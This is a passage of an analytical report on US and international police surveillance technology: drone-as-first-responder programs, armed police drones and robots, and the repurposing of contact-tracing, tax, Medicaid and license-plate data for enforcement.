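The most common calls are for disturbances, not violent crimes. In the 2020 award entry, disturbances made up 37% of roughly 2,500 missions and psychological evaluations 16%. CBS 8 obtained records of 8,883 flights from January 2022 to February 2024, and disturbances were again the largest group, at 17%. Government Technology analyzed the whole program to 2024 and put disturbances at nearly 12%, mental health evaluations at 6% and domestic violence at 5%. The counts clearly use different categories, so the falling share of disturbances may mean very little.

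These calls are hard to sort into emergencies and routine work. A disturbance call can be about loud music or a man with a knife, and officers on a welfare check may find a body. Sending a camera first makes the most sense when nobody knows how serious a call is. This is the best argument for the program, but it also justifies a flight to almost any call.

A significant share of flights have no public explanation. WIRED analyzed 10,000 flights from July 2021 to September 2023 and could not link about one in ten to a specific call, according to Axios' *Chula Vista is pioneering police drones* (2024). CBS 8 found that the department had withheld the reason for 11% of flights by labeling them a "protected call type", and these may largely be the same flights. For nearly 500 others, the stated reason was an "unknown problem". The department says this can mean a caller who only screamed. That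 is a good reason to send someone, but a resident reading the log learns little from the label.

WIRED also estimated, according to EFF, that an average flight exposes nearly 5,000 residents to the drone's camera, mainly in Black and brown neighborhoods. Poorer residents were exposed far more often than wealthier ones. The estimate comes from flight paths, so it counts people the drone could have filmed. If operators follow the camera rule, far fewer people should have their faces or yards appear in the video.

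The neighborhood pattern partly follows demand, since the first launch sites served the dense western part of the city, where about 70% of priority calls came from. But people who live there are under more flights even if only their neighbors make those calls.

### Response times, avoided visits and people found

Police departments' main argument for drones is speed, and in Chula Vista the drones do arrive sooner. Two of the comparisons below come from the magazine Western City, the 2024 one from Government Technology, and the last from Axios' *How San Diego police are using AI-powered drones* (2025).

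| Calls | Drone | Patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Priority 1 (life-threatening) | 3.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Priority 2 | 6.2 minutes | 10.5 minutes |
| Priority 1, 2024 | About 3.5 minutes | Nearly 8 minutes |
| 911 calls | 4–5 minutes | 6–9 minutes |

The department prefers to cite a more impressive average, 97 seconds, which covers only the missions where the drone arrived before the patrol car (17,170, or about two-thirds of the total). The comparisons in the table are fairer, though the teleoperator chooses which calls the drone attends and may pick those close to a launch site.

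A drone also can't stop a fight or treat a wound. Drone response times don't show whether officers arrive sooner or act differently because of the video, which would be a more useful measure. Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026) reports that Oceanside's pilot program cut response times for top-priority calls by half, but that means much less if the drone's arrival counts as the response.

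The best-known example of police acting differently because of a drone is a 2019 call about a man waving what looked like a pistol outside a taco shop. A drone was overhead 84 seconds after the 911 call began, about five minutes before officers arrived, and its remote operator watched the man light a cigarette with the "gun". Officers approached knowing it was a lighter, then arrested him for being under the influence of narcotics. The drone may well have saved his life. But this is one case, and nobody has compared police shootings in cities with and without drone programs.

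Closing calls without sending an officer is a more measurable benefit. Chula Vista reports closing 4,629 calls this way, or 19% of missions, and Oceanside reports nearly a third of its 20 to 30 calls a week. If a fight in a park has already broken up, for example, the drone can confirm that and no patrol car needs to go. This makes the program less coercive in one respect, because a person who never meets an officer can't be searched or arrested. These figures come from the departments themselves, and EFF is right that independent researchers should check them. On a busy night, some of these calls might have received no visit even without a drone.

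Chula Vista also reports that drones played a role in 4,138 arrests, about one for every six missions. CBS 8 found only 21 arrests or citations in its records of 8,883 flights. Both figures can be accurate. Those records listed most flights as assisting officers, so an arrest by a patrol officer on the ground was probably recorded as an assist.

There is little evidence of how often police drones find or rescue people. In October 2023, a Chula Vista drone located a burning car after callers gave the wrong location, and officers pulled the driver out seconds before flames engulfed it. Las Vegas police reported finding a missing child with a drone's thermal camera in January 2026. But Chula Vista's four headline statistics cover arrests, officer visits avoided, times the drone arrived first and response time, not people found or rescued.

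Maftah's presentation, which opposes Berkeley's proposal, includes a comparison of San Francisco clearance rates (the share of crimes police solve) that isn't evidence either way on whether drones help solve crimes. It compares changes in the rates for crimes that drones often attended and crimes they rarely did. The improvement sped up by 0.6 percentage points in the first group and 5.9 in the second. Maftah calls the comparison descriptive but concludes that the high-drone crimes did worse. That gap comes entirely from arson, where the clearance rate rose from 9% to 27%. Without arson, the second group's average falls to −0.9 points, slightly below the high-drone group's.

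### Drones over protests

Customs and Border Protection (CBP) brought Predator drones, a type the military also flies, to the southern border in 2005 to search for drug smugglers and migrants. The drones were therefore enforcement tools from the start, but they were later used to watch different people.

On 29 May 2020, a Customs and Border Protection (CBP) Predator drone circled Minneapolis during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. CBP said it was providing "situational awareness" to federal partners but would not name the agency that had asked for it, according to WRAL's *Customs and Border Protection drone flew over Minneapolis to provide live video*. Gizmodo pointed out that Minneapolis is outside the 100-air-mile border zone where CBP's drones normally have clearance to fly. CBP cited as its legal basis a policy that lets local, tribal, state and federal agencies request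 its aircraft.

Drones were a small part of that summer's aerial surveillance. CBP confirmed to Smart Cities Dive that it had recorded 270 hours of footage over 15 cities, including 5.5 hours over Minneapolis. It used Predators only there and in Del Rio, Texas, and relied on helicopters and crewed planes for the rest. CBP said none of the cameras could identify a person or read a license plate. According to *Pentagon* (Baldor, 2020), the National Guard also flew reconnaissance planes over protests, and the Air Force inspector general found that these flights did not break the rules on military intelligence about Americans.

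The next known Predator flights over protests came in June 2025, when crowds in Los Angeles demonstrated against raids by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). 404 Media's *CBP Confirms It Is Flying Predator Drones Above Los Angeles* reports that the aircraft flew without a callsign and that CBP acknowledged them only after reporters had identified them from air traffic recordings. palabra's *Predator drones shift from border patrol to protest surveillance* reports that the flights continued for at least four more days. US officials told palabra that the flights broke with a policy of keeping Predators away from demonstrations.

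The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CBP, said the aircraft were supporting ICE and other federal partners and protecting officers. It denied "surveillance of First Amendment activities". But on 10 June it posted drone footage online with the caption "LA rioters" and told California's politicians to call off the "mob". It isn't clear that a Predator filmed the footage. Five senators objected in a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2025) that the department's privacy rules restrict such video to authorized staff who need it. Publishing the footage is also hard to reconcile with the stated aim of protecting officers.

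In both cities the justification was that CBP may help an agency that asks. A flight's legality therefore depends heavily on the requesting agency's authority, which outsiders can't check if nobody names the agency. CBP already lent its drones routinely before Los Angeles, so using them at a protest took only another request. Flight logs obtained by 404 Media show CBP drones helping ICE 50 times in the year to March 2025, and officials say the Predators have also monitored forest fires and provided surveillance for the Super Bowl.

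Much less is documented about local police. Maftah cites two California sheriffs' offices that flew drones over peaceful protests in Berkeley and Richmond in 2017, and says departments have classified such flights as "public safety" to avoid warrant requirements. San Diego police have used drones to monitor the Pride parade and Comic-Con. These events are not protests, but a police force that films them could easily film protests too.

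In May 2020 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ordered the state to stop using drones in Paris to check compliance with the Covid-19 lockdown. The Paris police said the drones flew high and kept no recordings. The court found that they could still be used to identify people, so the flights needed a proper legal framework. That December it also stopped the Paris police from using drones to watch demonstrations. Parliament responded in 2022 with a law that allows police drones for listed purposes, including security at public gatherings. French police can therefore film protests again, but this was decided openly, unlike the American flights.

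### What critics predict and what the logs record

EFF predicted that police would promote drones as an answer to violent crime and then use them against homelessness and minor offenses. The logs partly support this. The Appeal reports that New Orleans police sent piloted drones mostly to minor incidents in 2025, including calls about homeless people and a man "involved in a disturbance with the hot dog guy". In San Francisco, 78% of missions were for property crime, so emergencies are a minority of the flights. Maftah describes this as mission creep, which seems too strong because burglary is ordinary police work.

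Critics also warn of constant aerial patrols, but the evidence for this is weaker. Chula Vista's policy forbids general surveillance and patrol, and the city's drone flights have become less frequent. Lipton and Hussain (2026), in *EFF to San Francisco Police*, say San Francisco police have already expanded drone use beyond their written policy and that a new draft could permit sweeping surveillance of San Francisco. The second claim is a prediction about a policy that was still a draft in September 2026.

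A lawsuit in Sonoma County, California, alleges a more gradual expansion of drone use. According to the residents' lawyer, the county began using drones to find unlicensed cannabis farms in remote areas, and later filmed yards, swimming pools and hot tubs to enforce building and property codes. One resident learned that a drone had photographed her outdoor bath. The county says it takes the allegations seriously, and no court has ruled on them yet. The outcome may have little effect elsewhere, since EFF lists only four states, including California, where courts have held that aerial surveillance without a warrant can violate constitutional protections.

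Flight logs can't resolve the most important disagreement because they record where the drone went, not what its camera filmed. The video would show that, but Chula Vista fought for about four years to withhold it. Arturo Castañares, a newspaper publisher, asked for footage in 2021, and the city replied that all of it was investigative and so exempt from disclosure. His lawyer argued that police launch these drones before they know whether there is anything to investigate. An appeals court rejected the blanket exemption in December 2023, and the city eventually had to hand over footage and pay Castañares's legal fees.

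Public objections have also stopped some uses early. Nashville's police ended a drone trial in August 2026 after residents and the city council learned that it had begun without a vote. In New Orleans, police dropped a draft rule that would have let their drones carry weapons.

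## Weapons on robots and drones bought for safety

Police use robots to keep officers out of danger, for example in raids and around suspected bombs, as EFF's *Drones and Robots* describes. Working from a distance also protects officers who use a robot to hurt someone, so a department can turn a safety robot into a weapon without buying a new robot. Police in Dallas did this during a single standoff.

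### The Dallas robot

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, shot and killed five police officers at a protest in downtown Dallas. Police cornered Johnson in a college building and tried to negotiate, then killed him by detonating explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot. The Las Vegas Review-Journal (2018) reported that no US police department had used a robot this way before.

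The police chief, David Brown, said he made the decision because negotiations had failed and he wanted to end the threat to his officers. According to FOX 2 Detroit's *No charges against Dallas police for killing July 7 ambush sniper*, the command staff agreed. Nobody outside the department seems to have taken part in the decision. US police may generally kill to stop someone who is about to kill, whatever weapon they use, and Brown appears to have relied on that authority. No department had done this before, so he had no established practice to follow or break.

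On 31 January 2018, nearly nineteen months later, a grand jury declined to charge the officers. The review was also routine, because a grand jury must examine every police shooting, as the prosecutor noted in CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. A grand jury decides only whether to charge someone with a crime, not whether police should kill with robots or under what conditions. KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018) adds that the authorities withheld the transcripts of the negotiations, so the public can't check Brown's main reason for acting.

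The killing may well have been justified, because sending officers in could have led to more deaths. The decision was one chief's improvisation, not drift, but it would have become drift if police departments had gradually made it normal practice.

### North Dakota's drone law

In 2013, Rick Becker, a Republican state representative in North Dakota, introduced a bill to require search warrants for police drone surveillance and keep weapons off the drones, but it failed. His second attempt, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1328*, originally banned lethal weapons and nonlethal ones, including pepper spray, bean bag guns and sound-based weapons. The version that became law in 2015 banned only lethal weapons.

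The police wrote most of the bill's final text. In testimony attached to the North Dakota House Judiciary Committee's *2017 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2017), police lobbyist Bruce Burkett recalled that legislators had asked law enforcement to bring back a draft it could accept. The police cited an emergency in which a suspect is barricaded in a building and a SWAT team might want to use pepper spray from a drone. Becker accepted the change as a compromise because the bill still required warrants. The bill passed the House 78–14 and the Senate 29–17, according to LegiScan's *ND HB1328* (2015).

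North Dakota's new law left its police with fewer options for arming drones than police in most states had, though with more than Becker had intended. The Grand Forks Herald checked state laws and found that six other states banned all weapons on police drones, while the remaining 43 had no ban. It was therefore a little unfair for news reports, such as New Hampshire Public Radio's *North Dakota Legalizes Armed Police Drones* (2015), to call North Dakota the first state to legalize armed police drones.

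At first, the police refused to arm their drones. The Grand Forks County sheriff's department, then the only agency in the state cleared to fly them, had adopted a policy in 2012 against arming them. "State law is so wide open that you can, but we're not going to," Sheriff Bob Rost told the Herald. Becker still wanted a full ban, arguing that departments change their policies.

Police opinion had shifted by 2017, when Becker proposed a full ban and Burkett objected only to a section that let people sue. The committee still opposed the bill 9–4, and the House voted to keep nonlethal weapons legal, according to Say Anything Blog's *House Votes to Allow Non-Lethal Weapons on Drones After Heated Debate*.

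When Becker tried again in 2019, a lobbyist for the state's sheriffs opposed the ban itself and called less-lethal weapons an option for keeping citizens and officers safe. Becker asked what had changed, and the lobbyist replied that the earlier statements came from a different police association and that the sheriffs had not been organized at the previous session. The North Dakota House Judiciary Committee's *2019 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2019) also record one legislator saying that tear gas or smoke dropped from a drone could be a good "crowd deterrent". The committee opposed the ban again, this time 8–6.

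In four years, the argument for these weapons had expanded from use against one barricaded suspect to use against crowds. Several speakers were thinking of the large protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline. There is no sign that police use of the weapons expanded too. When asked in 2017 about drones that deliver tear gas, Burkett did not know of any.

### Axon's drone for school shootings

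Axon, which makes the Taser stun gun, had an AI Ethics Board of outside experts that spent more than a year studying a proposed trial of Taser-armed drones. Police would have used the drones only where an officer might otherwise have fired a gun. In the spring of 2022, the board voted 8–4 against even this limited trial, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022).

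On 2 June, nine days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places and link them to live camera surveillance. Government Fleet reported that a human operator would make every decision to use force and that the full system would be ready in 2024.

Axon's ethics board had never considered the drones as an answer to mass shootings, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). The company was already developing the drones, and within weeks of the board's vote it presented them as a response to such shootings. Smith denied exploiting the tragedy and told the Associated Press that the idea could save lives and belonged in the public debate, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022).

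The board could advise Axon but could not stop it. Its members could resign, and nine did on 6 June. Axon paused the project amid the criticism, but in April 2023 it said it still saw opportunities in "less-lethal robotic payloads", and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. By then Axon had not shipped an armed drone, and it had set up a new advisory council, which one of its own executives leads.

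Axon's best argument is that a stun-gun drone could replace a gun. The company estimated that police could probably have used one instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings, but did not explain its analysis when The Markup asked. Even if the estimate is right, it leaves out cases where police would use a drone on someone they would otherwise have talked to or left alone. Former board members warned in January 2023 that officers might use force more often if they saw people only as figures on a screen. They based this on research into military drones, so the evidence for police is indirect.

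### San Francisco's two votes

California requires police to get local approval for their military equipment, so San Francisco's police needed permission to follow Dallas in using robots armed with explosives. On 29 November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to allow this in extreme situations where lives were at stake (Lauer, 2022). In the police department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), police chief William Scott called this a "last resort option" and cited the growing threat of mass violence.

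The vote drew fierce criticism, and people demonstrated outside City Hall the following Monday. The next day, a week after the first vote, the supervisors unanimously banned the use of robots for deadly force, according to Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022). OPB's *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022) reports that the ban was only "for now" and that the supervisors sent the question back to a committee.

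Both votes were open and democratic. The second was possible because the public learned of the plan before anyone had used a robot, whereas people in Dallas learned of the idea after Johnson was dead.

But supporters of the first policy had a reasonable case, because a written policy limited to extreme cases could restrict police more than having no policy. Dallas police used a robot to kill someone when no US department had an established practice for it, which suggests that the absence of a rule doesn't prevent such killings. The supervisors' explicit ban is stricter still, but it covers only deadly force. EFF argues that cities should also stop robots and drones from using pepper spray, rubber bullets or Tasers.

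### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so (Crowe, 2022, *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots*). Their immediate concern was viral videos in which individuals had attached guns to robots bought on the open market. The companies said they would review customers' plans "when possible" and look for technical ways to reduce the risk. They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defense and law enforcement.

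There is no clear evidence that any of the six signatories has armed a robot itself, but it's hard to say that the pledge has held, because robots have been armed after they were sold. According to the research firm Kharon, China's military released a video in April 2025 of a Unitree robot dog firing a rifle. *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* reports that Chinese army units near the Indian border have been receiving modified Unitree robots since 2024. American Marines tested a Unitree robot with a rocket launcher in November 2023.

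Unitree has said it does not sell to China's military, and Kharon could not establish how the army got the robots. Universities are one possible route, since at least eight of Unitree's university customers hold licenses for classified defense work. In December 2022, two months after Unitree pledged to review its customers' plans, one of these universities stated that its Unitree purchase was for "weapon science and technology". If Unitree had been doing those reviews, this purchase should have been easy to catch.

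Boston Dynamics still prohibits customers from arming its robots, while supporting their use in public safety. But the pledge doesn't bind affiliated companies. Connolly, writing for the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, points out that Hyundai Rotem, a sister company, has a military robot "based on Spot", Boston Dynamics' four-legged model.

Skydio, which supplies many of the drones US police use, did not sign the pledge. In June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said the company had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its drones, and that such bans were "ultimately misguided". EFF takes this to mean that Skydio will not restrict any of its customers. This reading goes further than Bry's statement, which was about the military, but a police department could reasonably ask for the same terms.

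### Pepper-spray drones in schools

The Texas company Mithril Defense has now put a version of Axon's idea into schools. Its system, Campus Guardian Angel, keeps small drones in boxes in the hallways. When a teacher presses an emergency button, pilots in Austin fly the drones toward the attacker, aiming to arrive within 15 seconds. Justin Marston, the chief executive, told Central Florida Public Media (2025) that the drones first sound a siren and order the person to surrender, and then use pepper spray. They can also ram people at high speed.

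Few schools are involved, and early claims overstated the number. The Washington Times (2025) reported in November 2025 on a trial with 500 drones at "dozens" of schools, most of which the company would not name. But Blad (2026), in *Drones to Stop School Shootings*, counted only eight schools with plans for a pilot in May 2026. By late July there were at least nine, according to *Some schools installing pepper-spraying drones to help stop active school shooters* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026). The same week, *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (CBS News, 2026) described schools in Colorado, Florida and Georgia as the first to add the drones, so the "dozens" reported earlier probably included drills and demonstrations.

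In October, Roebuck (2026) reported in *Could drones stop a school shooter?* that Deltona High School in Florida was the first to install the drones. The school has 1,700 students and planned for 39 drones. As of May, nobody had used the drones in a real shooting, and the later reports describe only installations and tests.

The company's best argument is that its drones can respond quickly. A company official told WSVN that school shootings typically last 120 seconds, which is often too short for police to arrive in force. But speed in a demonstration against a mannequin is weak evidence. The drones can break some windows, but they can't fly through closed doors, and teachers close doors during a lockdown. EFF also asks what happens if an attacker shoots at a drone while students are running behind it.

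Legislators, school officials and the company all had a part in the decision, and any of them could have refused. Florida and Georgia each approved about $550,000, so the pilot schools pay nothing, much like a town that accepts a surplus armored truck. If the grants end, the schools will have to pay for the leases themselves. A lease costs about 50 cents per square foot a year, or $100,000 for a 200,000-square-foot school.

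School drones could also be put to wider use because they sit idle. Most schools will never have a shooting, and a principal with dozens of unused drones might eventually want one sent to a fight. Nobody has reported this, but the installations are only months old. A more immediate concern is who would decide to use the pepper spray, since the drones' pilots work for a private company in another state.

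### How rare armed police machines remain

Dallas appears to be the only case in which US police have killed someone with a robot. Lauer noted in 2022 that police rarely send robots to confront suspects. EFF has campaigned against armed police robots since 2021 and would have strong reason to publicize any case in which police used a drone's weapon on someone, but its June 2026 warning cites only Bry's remarks and the school pilots.

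US residents have limited legal protection from armed police drones and robots, including the seven state bans the Herald found in 2015 and San Francisco's policy. Guariglia (2026) therefore overstates the gap in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, written for EFF, by claiming that no laws protect them. A better criticism is that the existing rules are incomplete. North Dakota's law covers only aircraft, so it would not apply to a ground robot like the one in Dallas.

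## Health, tax and traffic records used for enforcement

Brunswick no longer had its Peacekeeper armored truck after it went to Waterville. But a tax office that sends a million addresses to an immigration agency keeps them all, and the copy costs almost nothing. Taxpayers see no change, because they send the same form to the same office as before. Residents can complain to their council about an armored truck, but they can't object to a transfer of records they haven't heard of.

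A transfer of records is also harder to undo than a transfer of equipment. A police department that returned a tracked vehicle after the 2015 order could no longer use it, but an agency that deletes a file may already have copied it into other systems or sent officers to the addresses in it.

Officials face few practical obstacles to using records, so the law is the main limit on what they do with them. Confidentiality laws often make an exception for criminal investigations, and much of the debate in Singapore and the United States has been about how far these exceptions extend.

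### Singapore's contact-tracing records

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the TraceTogether phone app, and later also a wearable token, used Bluetooth to record which other users a person had been near. The encrypted record stayed on the phone for 25 days, and the health ministry collected it only if the user tested positive. The minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, told Parliament in June 2020, "This data is only used for contact tracing" (Balakrishnan, *TraceTogether Programme*, 2020).

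That was wrong when he said it, because Section 20 of Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code lets police order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation, and TraceTogether was not exempt. The public learned this on 4 January 2021, when a junior minister, Desmond Tan, confirmed it in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (2021). The next day, in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021), Balakrishnan admitted, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier."

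Singapore's government had tied looser pandemic restrictions to a 70% sign-up rate for TraceTogether, which the country reportedly reached two weeks before the disclosure that police could use the app's data. In *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether*, the opposition leader, Singh (2021), told Parliament that some residents suspected officials of holding the news back until the target was met. An oversight seems at least as likely, because the police power already covered every kind of data and nobody had to decide to extend it to the app. A new database can fall under existing police powers as soon as it is created, unless someone thinks to write an exemption.

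The government acknowledged its error within days, and Parliament passed a law in February. The law applies purpose limitation, the legal rule that data collected for one stated purpose may not be used for an incompatible one, but makes an exception for police. According to Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), agencies could use the records only for contact tracing or for seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. An official who misused them faced a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison, or both. The government also had to delete the data once the pandemic ended.

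In *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, Tan (2021) added that only officers of inspector rank or above could ask for the data, and that they needed approval from the Criminal Investigation Department. Several members of Parliament wanted to include more crimes, such as molestation. Tan agreed that the data would help solve those crimes but refused to add them because they were less serious than the seven categories. Singh would have preferred no police access at all, but his party backed the bill because it gave people more privacy than the existing code did.

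Police asked for TraceTogether data in a murder case from May 2020, but got nothing useful because the suspect's phone didn't have the app. Shanmugam (2022) confirmed in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* that police had made no further requests by April 2022. The government deleted the data by February 2024, except for the records from the murder case, which police are keeping indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence, according to the ministry's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024).

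Police access to similar data caused a larger backlash in Germany, although the case was smaller. After a man died from a fall outside a restaurant in Mainz in November 2021, police looking for witnesses obtained guest data from Luca, an app that recorded visits to venues for contact tracing. *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (Murphy, 2022) reports that the local health office simulated an infection at the restaurant to release the data, and that police reached at least 21 guests. The state's data protection commissioner opened proceedings and said the episode had shaken citizens' trust (*Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der Luca-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft*). Politicians warned that the episode would help groups opposed to all pandemic restrictions, according to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022). German law already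 forbade this use of the data, so the Mainz case was closer to abuse than to a drift in the app's purpose.

### How tax records reached immigration officers

In 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects US federal taxes, gave thousands of taxpayers' addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Three lawsuits have made this transfer unusually well documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) describes each step:

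1. **Request.** ICE sent the IRS a file on about 1.28 million people and asked for their last known addresses.
2. **Legal exception.** Tax records are confidential, but section 6103(i)(2) of the tax code allows some disclosures for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. The requesting agency must supply the taxpayer's name and address. The information may go only to staff "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation.
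3. **Agreement.** The two agencies had signed a memorandum on how ICE would make requests. It created no new power to share data, since that had to come from the statute.
4. **Matching.** The IRS compared ICE's file with its own records. For most of the people it found, it matched the name and tax number without checking the address. ICE's address field only had to contain a five- or nine-digit number that could stand in for a zip code.
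5. **Action against a person.** The IRS disclosed 47,289 addresses, about 4% of those requested, and a single ICE employee received them. With an address, officers can go and look for someone. The Congressional Research Service doesn't mention any arrests that followed.

The requirement to supply an address works for an investigator who already knows a good deal about one suspect, but poorly for a bulk search, because an agency mostly asks for addresses when it doesn't have reliable ones. Some entries in ICE's address field read "Unknown Address".

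In February 2026 the IRS admitted that it had acted on incomplete addresses, and estimated that this affected less than 5% of the disclosures, or fewer than 2,400 people. But the judge found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times, according to Fortune's *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE 'approximately 42,695 times'* (2026). She counted everyone the IRS had matched by tax number, because it had not checked any of their addresses.

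| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 | District court, Washington | The IRS may share records with ICE only in strict compliance with the statute |
| 5 February 2026 | District court, Massachusetts | ICE and its parent department may not use the records they received |
| 24 February 2026 | Appeals court, Washington | The agreement itself is probably lawful, so the court would not block it |
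| 8 September 2026 | Appeals court, Washington | The November order stands, because the matching procedure probably broke the law |

The two appeals court rulings are consistent. In February the judges considered only the text of the agreement and found that the statute allows the IRS to give out addresses in response to a proper request. In September a panel considered what the IRS had done and found that it had probably violated the statute by not requiring ICE to supply an address and by not limiting the records to people working on the investigations. The government had argued that an officer could be "personally and directly" engaged in an investigation that begins with a high-level view of the data, but on that reading the phrase would exclude hardly anyone.

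The Massachusetts order matters because ICE already had the addresses, and the November order could only stop further transfers. The government has appealed. At a hearing in October 2026, the appeals judges repeatedly suggested that the government's argument could let it target nearly anyone's private returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. They don't appear to have ruled yet.

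### Medicaid records

Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, has about 79 million enrollees. The agency that runs it long had a policy of not sharing patients' data with ICE, and since at least 2013 ICE had a policy of not using such data for immigration enforcement, according to MyAttorneyUSA's *Basic Medicaid data can be shared with ICE* (2026). The agency began sharing the data in June 2025. Before then, officials had told applicants that their information would not be used for immigration enforcement, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *HHS shares personal information on Medicaid recipients with immigration enforcement agency*.

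Twenty-two states sued, and in August 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily blocked the sharing of their residents' Medicaid data. In December he allowed part of it to resume, writing that sharing basic biographical, location and contact information was "clearly authorized by law" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules Trump administration can share illegal immigrants' Medicaid data*). The earlier promise was only a policy, which the administration could change by explaining why. Singapore's Parliament had turned its assurances into a statute, which officials can't withdraw on their own.

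Which Medicaid data ICE may see now depends on where a patient lives. In the states that sued, it can get addresses, phone numbers, birth dates and immigration status, but no sensitive health records and nothing about citizens or lawful permanent residents. The court placed no limits on data from the other 28 states, according to the Bangor Daily News' *ICE using Medicaid to find immigrants* (2026). In September 2026, Judge Chhabria also barred ICE from having data on immigrants with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*.

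He was much more critical of the plan to share anything beyond the basic data. The Washington Times reported that he called the policies "totally unclear" and wrote that they did not seem to come from "a coherent decisionmaking process". This is the more worrying finding under the definition of drift used here, because it suggests that officials opened the records before working out what the new purpose required.

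### License-plate cameras

An automated license plate reader photographs each passing car and stores the plate number, time and place. Companies sold these cameras to towns as a way to catch car thieves and find missing people. By May 2025 one company, Flock Safety, had cameras in more than 5,000 communities, according to 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*. A police department that opts into Flock's national lookup tool can search camera records from other states, typically without a warrant.

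Much is known about these searches because Flock's system keeps audit logs that include a reason for each one. 404 Media found that local police around the country had given "immigration" as the reason or had searched on ICE's behalf. *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* describes a January 2026 log from Ball State University in Indiana, in which Florida's wildlife police listed "immigration" as the reason for 38 searches. The officers, who usually enforce fishing and hunting law, had searched cameras on a campus several states away, and the university could have learned of it only by reading its log.

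Immigration agencies can also benefit from the cameras in two other ways:

- A police department can share its cameras directly. At least eight agencies in Washington state did this with the US Border Patrol at some point in 2025, according to the University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025).
- The cameras can search automatically. Many departments let Flock compare every passing plate with FBI lists of wanted vehicles, and one of these lists covers people ICE is looking for, as EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) explains.

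The automatic comparison is the clearest example of function creep, because a town that joined to find stolen cars would see no difference if the list also included immigration targets. Direct sharing requires a decision by someone in the department, though not necessarily by the council that paid for the cameras.

The logs probably undercount immigration searches, because a search logged as "investigation" would not appear in a count of searches for "immigration". However, some searches in that count may have concerned serious crimes by immigrants. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Institute for Justice, 2026) lists more than 100 incidents of misuse, including wrongful stops and officers stalking romantic partners. Stalking is abuse by an individual officer, whereas a search for ICE may break no rule where state law and department policy allow it.

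Public scrutiny has changed Flock's system. In August 2026, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said cities could now block outside searches tied to immigration (Rankin and Lauer, 2026, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*). If the block relies on the reason an officer selects for a search, an officer could get around it by selecting a different reason.

It has become harder to check whether log entries are honest. *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*, from the campaign site Have I Been Flocked, quotes a police department's explanation that logs of searches by outside agencies have not shown license plates or officers' names since 11 December 2025. The stated aim was to protect officers and active investigations, which is reasonable for a live case but less so for a search from two years ago. Officers also now choose the reason for a search from a list. The fuller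 log stays with the agency that made the search, so a town that doubts an entry has to ask that agency. Some towns are withdrawing access to their data. The same police department said it had reviewed its sharing and ended all out-of-state access.

### Combining the sources

Function creep can happen when records are linked, because one source can fill gaps in another. A Medicaid file has a home address that may be out of date, while a plate reader shows where a car was yesterday but may not show who drives it. An insurance record can connect the two by linking a name to a plate. An investigator with access to all three could find someone whom no single source would locate.

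ICE already has many such sources. A leaked list of its search tools, which 404 Media obtained and Techdirt's *404 Media Scores Leaked Document Detailing The Dozens Of Surveillance Tools* (2026) summarizes, includes:

- ISO ClaimSearch, a database of property and casualty insurance claims and vehicle information
- a nationwide store of plate locations from Vigilant Solutions and its partners
- consumer complaints to the Federal Trade Commission
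- Clearview AI's face recognition, "under specific circumstances"

Techdirt assumes that ICE, unlike the public, sees the names of people who complained to the trade commission. If so, someone who reported a scam may have made themselves easier for ICE to find. But the list apparently dates from 2024, so ICE may have dropped some of these tools and has certainly added others. The list shows which tools staff could use, but not how often they used them or against whom.

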